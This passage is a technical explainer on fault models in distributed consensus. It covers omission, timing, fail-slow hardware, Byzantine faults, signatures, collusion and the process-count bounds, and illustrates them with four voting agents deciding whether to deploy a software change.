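In round 2 all four agents send "deploy", and each agent that knows of at least three of these messages decides to deploy. As many messages could be lost in this round as in round 1 without changing the outcome. Under the send-omission model, every agent in this run is faulty, yet all four reach the same decision.

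No later round can overturn B's decision. B saw three votes for "deploy", so at most one agent had voted differently. Any agent that saw three or more votes therefore saw at most one dissenting vote and adopted "deploy", and any agent that saw fewer kept its own vote. If too many messages are lost, as when the group splits into halves, no agent sees three votes and the decision is delayed, but agents still can't reach different decisions.

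Hutle and Schiper use the same algorithm when processes crash and recover, and leave recovery to a lower layer of software. This approach doesn't cover a process that forgets its votes and then contradicts them, because the heard-of model describes only missing messages.

The objections to blaming a component are convincing for protocol proofs, where only the arrival of messages matters. But an operator still needs to know whether to replace A's network card, B's network card or the cable between them, and heard-of sets do not show which one failed. The designer also has to justify the new assumptions. "Any two agents hear of a common agent in every round" is a claim about a real network, and it can be as wrong as a guess about f. Such an error can be serious. Charron-Bost and Schiper cite a result by Santoro and Widmayer that transient losses, if they can affect any process, do as much damage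 in a synchronous system as having no bound on delay.

### Too early or too late

A *timing fault* occurs when a process gives the right response at the wrong time. Suppose a specification requires a response between a and b seconds after a request. A response that comes before a seconds have passed is an *early timing fault*, and one that comes after b seconds is a *late timing fault*, also called a performance fault.

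Late responses are the familiar kind of timing fault, and they can do more harm than missing ones. Suppose B asks A to test version 6 of a change, hears nothing before the deadline, and then asks it to test version 7. If A can only lose messages, any answer that arrives now must be about version 7, but if A can also be late, the answer may be about version 6. B then needs a way to tell old answers from new ones, such as numbering its requests.

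Early faults can cause harm when other processes depend on the waiting time. Suppose the agents agree to deploy a change at 14:00 unless someone objects first. A's clock is five minutes fast, so it deploys at 13:55. C sends its objection at 13:57, before the deadline, but A has already deployed. A took the agreed action, but too early, and a time-out would not have caught the error because it detects only lateness.

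A faulty clock can make a component act too early or too late. A clock is faulty if it runs faster or slower than its specification allows, or if it stops. If B's clock runs at twice the correct rate, a 60-second time-out expires after 30 seconds, and B, the faulty component, wrongly reports that A is late. A stopped clock has crashed, but it can cause a value fault in another component. If A uses it to timestamp messages, the timestamps are wrong.

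A timing fault can occur only if the specification defines when a response is due, because otherwise no response can be early or late. An asynchronous model sets no deadlines, so it has no timing faults, however long a message takes to arrive.

An omission is the limiting case of a late response, one whose delay is infinite. Charron-Bost and Schiper describe lost messages this way, and argue that it is artificial to treat timing and faults as separate parameters of a system. A protocol that works in rounds discards any vote that arrives after its round has closed, so a late vote has the same effect as a lost one.

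Unlike timing faults, omission faults can occur in an asynchronous model, but nobody can observe one at any finite time, because the message may still be on its way. Dwork and colleagues count a message as lost only if the recipient checks its buffer infinitely many times and never receives it.

### Hardware that slows down without stopping

Real components often become slow without stopping. *Fail-Slow at Scale* (Gunawi, Suminto and colleagues, 2018) collected 114 reports of this "fail-slow" hardware from 14 institutions, including companies, universities and national laboratories. The incidents date from 2000 to 2018, and the clusters ranged from 100 machines to more than 10,000. Engineers and operators who remembered the incidents wrote the reports. The study excluded known causes of slowness, such as ordinary contention for a disk, and counted each root cause only once per institution.

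The reports cover all the main types of hardware. Vibration cut the speed of some disks from 100 megabytes per second to 100 kilobytes per second. One network card slowed from a gigabit per second to a kilobit per second. A memory card ran at a quarter of its normal speed, and a failed power supply halved the speed of several processors. Of the 125 root causes that Gunawi and colleagues list, 66 were inside the device, in worn or defective parts or built-in software. Another 50 were outside it, in temperature, power, environment or configuration, and nine were unknown.

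Slowdowns often began as a different kind of fault. Devices mask small errors by correcting them or retrying, which takes little time when errors are rare. When errors become frequent, the device spends much of its time on repairs and slows down, though it still returns correct data. Faults also spread between components. In one case a fan stopped, the other fans sped up to compensate, and their vibration slowed the disks.

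One slow component could slow healthy machines too. The network card that dropped to a kilobit per second slowed an entire 100-machine cluster, because tasks on healthy machines waited for it and held slots that new jobs needed. Gunawi and colleagues also describe an experiment on a 30-machine cluster running Hadoop, a system that divides large computations among many machines. In it, one degraded network card reduced the cluster from 170 jobs an hour to one within four hours.

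Operators were slow to find the causes. They took minutes in 1% of cases, hours in 10%, days in 11%, weeks in 18% and months in 23%. The time is unknown for the remaining 37%. One vendor tried for months to reproduce a slowdown at its sea-level laboratory, but the hardware slowed down only at high altitude.

A time-out should in principle catch a component that takes too long, but the reports suggest several reasons why time-outs and similar checks failed:

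- **The component still answered.** A check that asks only whether a machine is alive passes a machine that is a hundred times too slow. In one case, a failing solid-state drive made every service on its machine hang, and Gunawi and colleagues note that monitoring the hardware or checking for signs of life could not have detected the problem.
- **The limit was too generous.** One group of operators set its alarm at 10,000 times the normal response time, because frequent false alarms teach people to ignore real ones. A normal response took 10 to 20 milliseconds, so the alarm went off only after 100 to 200 seconds. A component that was 1,000 times too slow would not have triggered it.
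- **Each error stayed below the threshold.** A batch of bad drives produced too few errors for the system to reject them, but enough repairs and retries to slow everything down. Nobody noticed for a month.
- **The comparison was with equally slow neighbours.** Hadoop starts a second copy of a task that lags behind the others. If two tasks both read from the machine with the slow network card, they lag equally, so neither stands out.

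Time-outs also made some incidents worse, because slow hardware caused jobs to time out and restart repeatedly. This used up other resources and spread one component's problem across the cluster. Dong, Hua and colleagues, in *Fail-Slow Hardware Failure Bug Analysis and Detection for Cloud Systems*, examined 48 real failures caused by slow hardware and also found that time-out mechanisms were among the software components vulnerable to slow hardware.

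Gunawi and colleagues acknowledge that their reports are anecdotes and cannot be used to estimate how often hardware becomes slow. Engineers are also more likely to remember severe incidents, so the collection probably overstates the typical damage. Lu, Xu and colleagues monitored 248,000 storage drives for ten months with a detector called Perseus and found 304 slow ones, or about one in 800. Isolating these few drives could reduce the 99.99th-percentile response time, measured per machine, by 48%.

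A designer can try to turn a slow component into a stopped one, since most software handles crashes better than slowness. One institution shut down any machine whose temperature or voltage approached its limits, reasoning that "a dead node is better than a slow node". But Gunawi and colleagues warn that an automatic shutdown may remove healthy machines, leave too few copies of the data, or disable a device when the fault is in the power supply next to it.

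Another solution is to avoid waiting for every machine. Some storage systems write three copies of each item and report success as soon as two are complete, while the third finishes in the background. Designers then don't have to decide how slow a machine must be to count as faulty. But this tolerates only one slow or crashed machine, so if one is slow and another crashes, every write has to wait for the slow one.

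## Byzantine faults

In the fault models so far, a faulty process sends only what its protocol tells it to send, though perhaps at the wrong time or not at all. A process with a *Byzantine fault* can do anything.

### An aircraft computer that could fail in any way

The model grew out of SIFT, an aircraft control computer of the 1970s. NASA was studying airliners that would save fuel by flying with much smaller stability margins and would therefore depend on the computer to fly safely. *SIFT* (Wensley, Lamport and colleagues, 1978) explains that testing could not show the computer was reliable enough, because the permitted failure rate was too low to measure. The designers had to prove its reliability mathematically, which meant deciding what a failed unit might do.

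Earlier research had often assumed simple failures, such as a wire stuck permanently at 0 or 1, but large integrated circuits can fail in much subtler ways. Wensley and colleagues therefore assumed nothing about how a unit fails and distinguished only between failed and working units. However "unrealistically malicious" a behaviour might seem, they would rule it out only if they could prove it improbable enough.

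SIFT ran each task on several processors, typically three, and any processor that used the result took a majority vote. Three processors are not enough to keep the clocks synchronized if one is faulty. SIFT's processors had to stay within about 50 microseconds of one another, so they reset their clocks at intervals. Traditionally, each of three clocks reads the other two and sets itself to the median of the three values. This should tolerate one bad clock, because the median is then either a good clock's value or a value between two good ones.

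Suppose clock X ticks 20 microseconds before clock Y, and clock Z is faulty. Z's pulse is so degraded that X registers it 10 microseconds before its own tick, while Y registers it 10 microseconds after its own. For X the order is Z, X, Y, and for Y it is X, Y, Z. Each good clock's own tick is in the middle, so it makes no adjustment. If this continues, X and Y drift apart until the system fails.

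Wensley and colleagues report a proof that no algorithm for three clocks can withstand such a fault, and they give an algorithm that works for four. Lamport later recalled that people had generally assumed three processors were enough to tolerate a single faulty one. Pease, Shostak and Lamport (1980) admit in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* that the SIFT team had assumed this too.

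Their paper states the problem without clocks or aircraft. Each of n processors has a private value, and at most f of them are faulty. Every correct processor has to compile a list with one value for each processor, so that:

1. all correct processors have the same list;
2. the entry for each correct processor is its actual private value.

Pease and colleagues call this *interactive consistency*. The entry for a faulty processor can be anything, as long as it is the same in every correct processor's list. Once their lists are identical, the correct processors can apply any fixed rule to them, such as a majority vote or a median, and get the same result.

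The name "Byzantine" came two years later, in *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982). The paper describes generals camped around an enemy city who communicate only by messenger and must agree on a plan, although some of them may be traitors. Lamport has said he wanted a story because Dijkstra's dining philosophers puzzle had attracted so much attention. He originally made the generals Albanian, but changed them to Byzantine after a colleague pointed out that Albanians might object.

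### Wrong values and conflicting values

Byzantine faults include several kinds of behavior, some harder to handle than others. The mildest is a *value fault*, in which a process gives the same wrong response to every observer.

Suppose A's tests call for "hold", but A reports "deploy" to B, C and D. After one round, all three have the same four votes, so they reach the same decision. If B, C and D all vote "hold", then "hold" wins three to one. A's false vote changes the result only if the others are closely divided. For example, if B votes "hold" while C and D vote "deploy", an honest vote from A would make a tie, which counts as "hold", but the false vote gives "deploy" a three-to-one majority.

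Lamport and colleagues accept this kind of influence. They argue that a few traitors can change the outcome only when the loyal generals are almost evenly split, and then neither decision could be called bad. This argument is reasonable for differences of opinion but weaker for software tests, because A may have suppressed the second report of a real bug.

If a task has one right answer, as most of SIFT's did, all correct processes return the same result. A majority vote finds that result as long as the correct processes outnumber the faulty ones, so three copies are enough to mask one value fault.

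*Equivocation* does more damage. Suppose the agents exchange votes only once. B and C vote "deploy", and D votes "hold". A tells B and C "deploy" but tells D "hold". B and C each count three votes to one and deploy the change. D counts two votes to two and holds it back. B, C and D are all correct and used the same rule, but they disagree. A could not have caused this disagreement by sending everyone the same vote.

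The difficulty arises only because several agents act on the votes. Barborak and colleagues point out that a single process that uses the result can count the votes itself, since the count fails only if that process fails. If several processes must act consistently, they first have to agree on what the votes were.

### The two-round exchange

The second round of the agents' protocol solves this problem. Each agent takes the majority of three reports of every other agent's vote, which is essentially the procedure that Pease and colleagues give for four processors with one fault.

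The votes are the same as before, but A now lies in the second round too. It tells B and C that D voted "deploy", C and D that B voted "hold", and B and D that C voted "hold". Each cell below lists the report that came directly from the voter, then the reports relayed by the other two agents in alphabetical order.

| Vote of | Reports that B has | Reports that C has | Reports that D has | Accepted by all three |
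|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | deploy, deploy, hold | deploy, deploy, hold | hold, deploy, deploy | deploy |
| B | (own vote) | deploy, hold, deploy | deploy, hold, deploy | deploy |
| C | deploy, hold, deploy | (own vote) | deploy, hold, deploy | deploy |
| D | hold, deploy, hold | hold, deploy, hold | (own vote) | hold |

B, C and D now have the same list, with three votes for "deploy" and one for "hold", so all of them deploy the change.

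The exchange works both for votes by correct agents and for A's own vote. C hears B's vote from B and from D, and both reports are true, so they outvote A's false report two to one. For its own vote, A may send any three values x, y and z to B, C and D. Since these three relay honestly, each ends up with x, y and z in some order and finds the same majority. If there are more than two possible votes and x, y and z all differ, none of the three finds a majority, and they all record the same default value. If A sends D nothing, D counts the missing vote as "hold" and relays that, so the three still agree.

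The exchange therefore reduces equivocation to a value fault. A can still influence which vote the others record for it, and that vote may be false, but they all record the same one. Similarly, Lamport and colleagues note that when a sensor is faulty, agreement ensures that all processors use the same reading, but only additional sensors can protect them from a meaningless one.

To tolerate f faults, the method of Pease and colleagues needs f + 1 rounds and at least 3f + 1 processes. It needs that many processes to distinguish a faulty sender from a faulty relay.

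### Collusion

Faulty processes do the most damage when they coordinate. Suppose both A and D are faulty, which is one more than the four agents can tolerate. B and C vote "deploy", and D tells everyone that it votes "hold". A tells B "deploy" but tells C "hold". In the second round, D backs up both of A's messages by telling B that A said "deploy" and telling C that A said "hold".

B now has two reports out of three that A voted "deploy", and C has two out of three that A voted "hold". B therefore counts three votes to one for deploying and deploys the change, while C counts a tie and holds it back.

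Two equivocating agents do not always cause such a split. If D had equivocated only about its own vote and had given B and C the same report of A's vote, B and C would have ended up with identical lists. The attack succeeds because A and D both lie about A's vote. Colluding agents can arrange this whenever they like, whereas two unrelated malfunctions would rarely produce it.

The Byzantine model allows for the worst coordination among up to f faulty processes. Pease and colleagues express this without mentioning intentions or knowledge. They write σ(A) for A's actual vote, σ(CA) for the vote that A reports to C, and σ(BCA) for what C then tells B about it. If C is correct, it relays honestly, so σ(BCA) = σ(CA). In general, a correct process q satisfies

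σ(pqw) = σ(qw)

for every recipient p and every chain of earlier senders w. If w is empty, the equation means that q reports its own value truthfully. A faulty process need not satisfy the equation at all. If A is faulty, σ(BA) and σ(DA) can differ from each other and from σ(A).

A protocol must succeed for every σ in which at least n − f processes satisfy the equation. The faulty processes may therefore send random noise, or the messages that conspirators would choose if they knew all the votes and could predict every move by the correct processes.

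### Signed messages

Much of A's power in the two-round exchange comes from misreporting what other processes sent, which signatures prevent. An *authenticated Byzantine fault* is any behaviour except forging or undetectably altering another process's signed message.

Once a correct process p signs a value, later recipients get it either unchanged or not at all. Pease and colleagues write this as σ(w′pw) = σ(pw) or NIL, where w′ is any sequence of processes that relay the message after p. If B signs a vote for "deploy", A can pass that vote on to D or withhold it. If A changes it to "hold", B's signature no longer matches, and D discards the message. This rules out all six of A's false relays in the table above. If every message carries a signature, A also cannot pretend to be B.

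A faulty process still has considerable freedom:

- It can lie about its own vote or test results.
- It can sign "deploy" for B and "hold" for D.
- It can relay a message to some processes and withhold it from others.
- It can sign on behalf of another faulty process. Lamport and colleagues deliberately assume nothing about traitors' signatures, so that colluding traitors can share them.
- It can resend an old signed message. If B signed "deploy" for version 6, A could present that vote again when the group considers version 7. Numbering the messages prevents this.

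Signatures make equivocation provable, though they don't prevent it. B already has a "deploy" signed by A when D forwards a "hold" that A also signed. Only A could have signed both, so B knows that A is faulty. B could not have known this from unsigned reports.

Under Pease and colleagues' rule for this case, a process collects every properly signed vote attributed to A. If the votes all match, it records that vote, and otherwise it records NIL. In the example, B, C and D each have both of A's votes, so they record NIL, which the agents' protocol counts as "hold". That makes two votes for each option, and all three hold the change back. They also agreed in the unsigned exchange, but there they deployed the change.

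A could try to show its second vote to only one agent at the last moment. To prevent this, an agent accepts a vote from A in round 2 only if another agent relays it. If f = 1, the relaying agent must be correct and has therefore sent the vote to everyone, as in the repaired flooding algorithm for omission faults.

Any signature can be forged, because it is only data that a faulty process could happen to produce. The designer can only make this unlikely, and how to do that depends on the cause of the fault. Lamport and colleagues suggest a simple scheme for random malfunctions. Each process has a secret odd number K. It signs a message M, written as a number, by multiplying M by K and taking the remainder after division by P, a power of two. With P = 16 and K = 5, the signature of message 3 is 15. Other processes check it by multiplying 15 by 13, the inverse of 5 modulo 16, which gives 195.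 Dividing 195 by 16 leaves a remainder of 3, which matches the message, so the signature is valid.

A process that malfunctions at random and doesn't have K in its memory has one chance in P of producing the right signature, and P can be very large. But the scheme doesn't protect against an intelligent attacker, who can calculate K from a single signed message. In the example, an attacker who sees 3 signed as 15 can work out that K is 5, because no other odd number below 16 turns 3 into 15. Stopping such an attacker requires real cryptography. A claim that a system has only authenticated Byzantine faults may therefore hold for random malfunctions but not for attacks.

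### What the adversary cannot do

Even without signatures, the Byzantine model gives the adversary less power than the phrase "any behaviour" suggests.

The adversary controls at most f processes, and those processes cannot impersonate correct ones. Lamport and colleagues assume that the recipient of a message always knows who sent it. Otherwise, a faulty process A could vote in the names of B, C and D, and counting votes would be pointless. Direct wires between processors identify the sender. If messages pass through a switching network instead, a faulty switch could disguise their origin, so the designer has to allow for Byzantine faults in the switches too.

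In the basic model, every message arrives as its sender wrote it, so the adversary also cannot interfere with messages between correct processes. Real links break, and Lamport and colleagues count a broken link as the failure of one of the processes it connects. With unsigned messages, f then has to cover both faulty processes and broken links.

Finally, the adversary can choose what correct processes receive, but it cannot make them deviate from the protocol. SIFT's hardware enforced this limit by letting each processor read other processors' memory but write only to its own. A faulty processor could therefore supply bad data but could not overwrite another processor's memory. Each unit also ignored improper control signals and used time-outs so that it never waited forever for a missing signal.

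If a message from A could rewrite B's program, B would no longer be a correct process, and the designer would have to count B towards f. A message can do this to conventional software only through a security flaw, but an AI agent can receive instructions and data through the same channel.

### Byzantine faults without malice

Equivocation can result from a hardware fault, without malice. Lamport and colleagues consider a design meant to prevent equivocation by having all processors read an input from the same wire. A faulty device can still put a marginal signal on that wire, which some processors read as 0 and others as 1. Driscoll, in *Murphy Was an Optimist*, calls such a signal "½". Its voltage lies between the range always read as 0 and the range always read as 1. Each receiver's reading depends on its threshold, which varies with manufacturing tolerances, temperature and supply voltage.

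Driscoll, an engineer at Honeywell, defines a Byzantine fault as any fault that presents different symptoms to different observers, and he notes that "Byzantine" does not mean "bizarre". His definition is narrower than the usual one because it excludes faults in which every observer sees the same wrong value.

His main example is from the space shuttle. On 13 May 2008, technicians were loading fuel for mission STS-124 when one of the shuttle's four main computers began to disagree with the other three. Three seconds later a second computer disagreed with all the rest, and NASA had to stop the countdown. During troubleshooting, the remaining two also began to disagree with each other, so no two of the four agreed.

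NASA's *System Agreement Failures* traces the problem to a cracked diode in a box that sent data to all four computers over a shared line. The computers themselves were not faulty. The crack made the diode act as a capacitor, which weakened some of the bits in each message. The computer with the least sensitive receiver was the first to miss these bits. As the crack widened, the bits weakened further, and the next computer missed them too. Each computer therefore had a different set of valid messages.

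A similar shuttle fault had occurred in a laboratory some 25 years earlier. A technician had fitted the wrong resistors at the end of a data line, and the reflected signals formed a standing wave. Two computers were connected where the wave was strong and two where it was weak, so the four computers split two against two. According to NASA, four computers were enough to tolerate such faults, but the shuttle's fault-handling software was not designed correctly to do so.

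A timing fault can have the same effect. TTP/C is a communication system for cars and aircraft in which each chip transmits at a scheduled time. Researchers exposed one of its early controller chips to heavy-ion radiation, which flipped bits in the chip's memory at random. The whole system failed in several of the many thousands of runs, usually because a corrupted time register made the chip transmit slightly too early or too late. When a message came slightly early, chips with fast clocks accepted it and chips with slow clocks rejected it.

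TTP/C's membership service then made the problem worse. It stopped chips from communicating if they disagreed about whether a message was valid, which split the network into two groups. Chips in the smaller group were supposed to shut down. But the faulty chip could be in the larger group, or rejoin after shutting down, and then split the remaining chips. Later versions of the chip have better protection against flipped bits.

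A message that some recipients accept and others reject also fits the definition of an omission fault. Signatures would not have helped in these cases, because the shuttle's computers disagreed about which messages had arrived intact, and TTP/C's chips disagreed about which had arrived on time. In both systems, the recipients needed to compare what they had received before acting on it, as the agents do in their second round.

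These individual cases show that accidental Byzantine faults happen, but not how often. Driscoll argues that designers can't reliably judge the frequency from experience. Safety-critical systems are usually required to fail no more than once in ten million to a billion hours, but a designer halfway through a career has spent fewer than 5,000 hours working directly with such a system. When the designer says a fault can't happen, it means only that nobody saw it in those hours.

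## How the classes nest and what each costs to tolerate

A designer who cannot tell how often Byzantine faults will occur could allow for them everywhere. That would be safe, because the Byzantine class includes every other kind of fault, but it would usually take more processes and messages. How many more depends on what the designer knows about delays and on whether processes can sign their messages.

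### One class inside another

Barborak and colleagues arrange seven classes of fault in order, so that each contains the one before it:

| Class | What it adds to the class above it |
|---|---|
| Fail-stop | The process stops, and the others can tell. |
| Crash | It stops without alerting anyone. |
| Omission | It loses some messages and carries on. |
| Timing | It responds too early or too late. |
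| Incorrect computation | It gives a wrong response, the same one to everybody. |
| Authenticated Byzantine | It tells different processes different things, or colludes. |
| Byzantine | It can also forge or alter other processes' messages when it relays them. |

One class contains another if it permits every behaviour the other permits. A crash, for example, is an omission fault in which the process loses every message from some moment on, and an omission is a timing fault in which the response is infinitely late.

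Suppose class G contains class F. Keep the limit f, the assumption about delays and the conditions for consensus the same. Every run that F permits is then also a run that G permits, which has two consequences:

- A protocol that works for G also works for F, because it succeeds in all of G's runs, and F's runs are among them.
- If no protocol works for F, none works for G either, because a protocol for G would also be a protocol for F.

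Theorists like to prove impossibility results for crashes because the results also hold for Byzantine faults. Fischer and colleagues considered only a single undetected crash, but their theorem also rules out deterministic consensus in an asynchronous system with a single Byzantine fault. Similarly, f crashes can force a protocol to run for f + 1 rounds, so f Byzantine faults can too.

Nothing follows in the opposite direction. Three processes that exchange unsigned messages cannot tolerate one Byzantine fault, but they can tolerate one crash.

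The requirement to keep the conditions the same is easy to overlook. A protocol for Byzantine faults guarantees nothing about what faulty processes decide, so a designer who needs uniform agreement cannot get it just by choosing a protocol for a wider fault class.

### Time and value

The single line hides the fact that a fault can concern when a message comes or what it contains. Powell (2004), in *Matching Distributed System Models to Reality*, treats these as separate dimensions. In time, a process may stop, omit messages, send them early or late, or follow no pattern at all. In value, its messages may be right, wrong in a way that recipients can recognise, or wrong in any way. The named models occupy only a few cells of the resulting grid:

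| Timing of messages | Right values | Recognisably invalid values | Any values |
|---|---|---|---|
| On time | correct process | | value fault |
| Stops for good | crash | | |
| Some missing | omission | | |
| Some early or late | timing fault | | |
| No pattern | | | Byzantine |

Powell also distinguishes false data from false information about data, such as who wrote it and when. This distinction separates authenticated Byzantine faults from those in the bottom right cell. With signatures, A can still send false data at any time, but it cannot name B as the author.

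Suppose process A always reports the right test result but may be an hour late, while process B is always on time but sometimes reports the wrong result. Neither class of fault contains the other. The smallest class that contains both lets a process be late, wrong or both. Freiling and Armknecht, in *Attacker Models and Assumption Coverage*, describe the structure in Powell's original 1992 paper as a lattice with a partial order, which means that some pairs of classes are unordered.

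Barborak and colleagues can nest the fault classes in a single sequence only because they define "incorrect computation" broadly. They count a right answer at the wrong time as a miscalculation, so the incorrect computation class includes timing faults. But they also point out that a check for bad timing can miss wrong data, and vice versa.

The line is therefore misleading if read to mean that protection against wrong values also covers every fault above them in the table. Suppose a server waits for test results from three agents and then takes the majority. It tolerates one wrong result, but if one agent crashes, which the line ranks as a milder fault, the server waits forever.

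A can equivocate, sending conflicting messages to different observers, even when every message is on time and in the right format, so neither dimension captures this fault. Equivocation greatly affects how many processes a system needs.

### Why 2f + 1, and why 3f + 1

When messages can be slow, a process cannot wait to hear from everybody, because up to f of the n processes may never answer. It must be ready to act once it has heard from n − f, counting itself. Another process may act after hearing from a different group of n − f. The two processes can contradict each other unless some member of both groups prevents it.

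Each group has n − f members, and there are only n processes in all, so the groups share at least

(n − f) + (n − f) − n = n − 2f

members. How large this overlap must be depends on what a faulty member can do.

If processes can only crash or lose messages, one shared member is enough, because it never sends the two groups conflicting messages. This requires n − 2f ≥ 1, or **n ≥ 2f + 1**.

If processes can be Byzantine, up to f of the shared members may equivocate, so the overlap must contain at least f + 1 members to guarantee a correct one. This requires n − 2f ≥ f + 1, or **n ≥ 3f + 1**.

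When f = 1, a group of three agents can act on the votes of any two, and two such pairs may share only one member. Suppose that member is A, which is faulty and votes "deploy" to B and "hold" to C. If B also votes to deploy and C votes to hold, each has the two votes it needs, and they act on opposite decisions. A group of four needs three votes to act, and any two sets of three agents share at least two members. If A is one of them, the other is correct and votes only once, so the two sets can't reach opposite decisions.

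The protocols of Dwork and colleagues rely on the same principle. A process proposes to the others a value that it has found acceptable. It decides on that value once enough processes have confirmed adopting it that no other value can become acceptable later.

The overlap argument shows why this method needs so many processes. Proving that every method needs that many requires an example in which any protocol with fewer processes fails. For crashes, the example splits 2f processes into halves, the same split that defeats uniform agreement under omission faults. In the crash case, every process is correct, and the halves receive nothing from each other because the network is slow. Each half decides alone because the other may have crashed.

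In a Byzantine example with three agents and f = 1, A is faulty and the network delays all messages between B and C. B votes "deploy" and C votes "hold", and A behaves towards each as though it had voted the same way. B cannot wait for C, which may have crashed. For all B knows, C also voted "deploy" before crashing, so validity requires B to decide "deploy". C decides "hold" by the same reasoning, so the two correct agents disagree. Signatures would not help, because A signs both sets of messages and B and C cannot compare them in time. The same result holds for any system of 3f processes, with each agent replaced by a group of f.

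### When one trusted process counts the votes

In many systems, 2f + 1 processes are enough to tolerate f faulty ones, even if the faulty ones send false messages. Suppose 2f + 1 agents run the same test, which has one right result, and a single trusted server acts on the result that most of them report. If at most f agents are faulty, at least f + 1 report the right result, so the server acts on the right one.

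The server can accept a result as soon as it has f + 1 identical reports, because at least one of them must come from a correct agent. The f + 1 correct agents will eventually supply that many, however slow the network is. Three agents can therefore mask one wrong report even in an asynchronous system.

Fewer processes are needed because only the server counts the reports. No other process acts on them, so two groups no longer have to overlap, and A gains nothing by sending a different report to another process. Trusting the server adds no risk if it is also the only process that uses the result.

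The 2f + 1 minimum also appears in research on diagnosis. Barborak and colleagues describe a model by Preparata, Metze and Chien in which processors test one another and a central arbiter, again a single trusted party, interprets all the results. To identify up to f faulty processors in every case, the system needs at least 2f + 1 processors, and at least f others must test each one.

The arrangement depends on a correct server and on identical inputs to the agents. If the server may be faulty, the designer has to replicate it, and the copies must agree with each other. If A, B and C test different versions of the software, correct agents can report different results, and there may be no majority. Ensuring that they all test the same version is itself a consensus problem if the request can come from a faulty process.

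Detection is cheaper still, as in Schneider's fail-stop processor, which runs its program on only f + 1 processors.

### The smallest system for each class

Dwork and colleagues determined the smallest number of processes that can reach consensus for four classes of fault, under several assumptions about delay.

| Fault class | Synchronous | Partially synchronous messages | Synchronous messages, partially synchronous processes | Asynchronous |
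|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | f | 2f + 1 | f | impossible |
| Omission | f | 2f + 1 | 2f or 2f + 1 | impossible |
| Authenticated Byzantine | f | 3f + 1 | 2f + 1 | impossible |
| Byzantine | 3f + 1 | 3f + 1 | 3f + 1 | impossible |

An entry of f means that a protocol can tolerate any number of faults, even a fault in every process. If every process is faulty, the conditions hold trivially because they apply only to correct processes. The third column is the same whether processes run at known relative speeds or are partially synchronous themselves, which surprised Dwork and colleagues. For omission faults in the fourth column, they proved that 2f + 1 processes are enough and that fewer than 2f are not, but they did not settle the case of exactly 2f. The last column follows from the impossibility result for crashes, because every other class in the table includes crashes.

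The fault classes form a steady progression, but the minimum number of processes needed to tolerate f faults does not rise at every step. In a synchronous system, the minimum is the same for crashes, omissions and authenticated Byzantine faults, and only unsigned Byzantine faults require 3f + 1 processes. If message delays are only partially synchronous, even crashes require 2f + 1, and Byzantine faults require 3f + 1 with or without signatures.

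Signatures help in a synchronous system because correct processes can always compare messages before they have to decide. Suppose three agents, one of them faulty, have to agree on what A said. B hears "deploy" from A, but C tells B that A said "hold". Without signatures, B cannot tell whether A equivocated or C is lying. B must record "deploy" because A is correct if C is lying. But if A is the faulty agent and told C "hold", C must record "hold" for the same reason, and the two correct agents record different votes. With signatures, C can show B a "hold" from A only if A signed one, so B can tell which of them is faulty.

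The entry of f for authenticated Byzantine faults is conditional. Dwork and colleagues note that the known synchronous algorithm assumes a distinguished sender that signs the initial values. Without such a sender, their guarantee about the decision is weaker and applies only when all processes start with the same value and none is faulty.

Suppose that up to two of the four agents can be faulty (f = 2), and that A and B vote "hold" while C and D vote "deploy", each with a valid signature. If all four tests called for "hold" and C and D are lying, the group must hold the change back. If all four called for "deploy" and A and B are lying, the group must deploy it. The messages are the same in both cases, and a signature proves only that C sent its vote, not that C's test produced it. Agents that vote on their own tests therefore need a correct majority, n ≥ 2f + 1, even in a synchronous system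 with perfect signatures.

One of Powell's examples is GUARDS, a computer architecture from the late 1990s for spacecraft, railways and nuclear propulsion. Its designers could choose how much redundancy to use, with up to four channels that each did the same work. To tolerate one fault, it needed four channels if a channel could fail in any way, three if the channels authenticated their messages and two if a channel could only crash. The authentication was a keyed checksum, which takes little computation and guards against malfunctions more than against attackers. In the two-channel version, each channel had to check itself and stop when it found an error.

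A system needs at least f + 1 components to keep working after f crashes, because one must still be running. With three channels, a majority can also outvote one wrong output.

Tolerating faults also requires enough links between processes. So far, every process has had a direct link to every other. If messages must pass through intermediaries, Barborak and colleagues report that the network must have a connectivity of at least 2f + 1 for unsigned messages but only f + 1 for signed ones. Connectivity is the smallest number of processes whose removal would disconnect the network, and it equals the number of routes available between two processes that have no intermediary in common. If B receives C's vote by several such routes, f faulty processes can corrupt at most f of the copies. B needs a majority of clean routes if the copies are unsigned, but only one if they are signed, because it can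 then recognise and discard an altered vote. In a group of seven with f = 2, each agent therefore needs at least five links without signatures and three with them.

### Adding one check at a time

The number of processes a protocol needs doesn't show how much work it takes to run. *Atomic Broadcast* (Cristian, Aghili and colleagues, 1985) makes that work easier to see by presenting a family of protocols for the same task. It concludes that a protocol becomes more complex and takes more resources to build and run as it tolerates more types of fault.

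*Atomic broadcast* requires all correct processes to accept the same messages in the same order, within a known time. The system is synchronous, and its processes have approximately synchronised clocks. All the protocols use *diffusion*, in which the sender timestamps the message and sends it to its neighbours. Each process that receives the message for the first time forwards it to all its neighbours except the one it came from. When a fixed time has passed since the timestamp, every process that has the message accepts it.

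**Omission faults.** A process with an omission fault never changes or delays a message, so any message that arrives is genuine. The receiver only has to recognise duplicates so that it doesn't forward the same message twice. A message reaches every correct process as long as the faults do not disconnect the network. *Method for broadcasting of information in a distributed computing network* (Aghili, Cristian and Strong, 1991), a patent on these protocols, also includes a version for omission faults that does not need synchronised clocks but no longer guarantees the order of messages.

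**Timing faults.** Now A may hold a message back and deliver it to B just before the deadline for accepting it. B would accept it, but the copy that B forwards would reach C too late. B therefore has to discard any message that arrives too late for the number of processes it has passed through, since each adds some delay. B also discards messages that arrive too early, which may come from a process with a fast clock.

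**Authenticated Byzantine faults.** A faulty process may now change the contents of a message or misstate how far it has travelled. Every process therefore signs a message before forwarding it, and the signatures serve as a record of the journey. In the patent, the receiver discards a message in any of these cases:

- A signature is false.
- The same process has signed twice, which could make the journey look longer and buy extra time.
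- The message has more signatures than the longest journey it could need.
- It arrives too early or too late.

The receiver must also handle equivocation. Suppose A sends "deploy" to B and "hold" to C with the same message number. When B and C forward these messages, each has two signed values for one number. They mark the message as invalid and forward the conflicting copy so that D can detect the conflict too. At acceptance time, no receiver accepts either value.

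Counting signatures replaces the clock in protocols that run in rounds. Decentralized Thoughts (2019) explains the rule with the Dolev-Strong protocol, in which a value that arrives in the last round must carry f + 1 signatures. At least one signer must therefore be correct and have already passed the value on.

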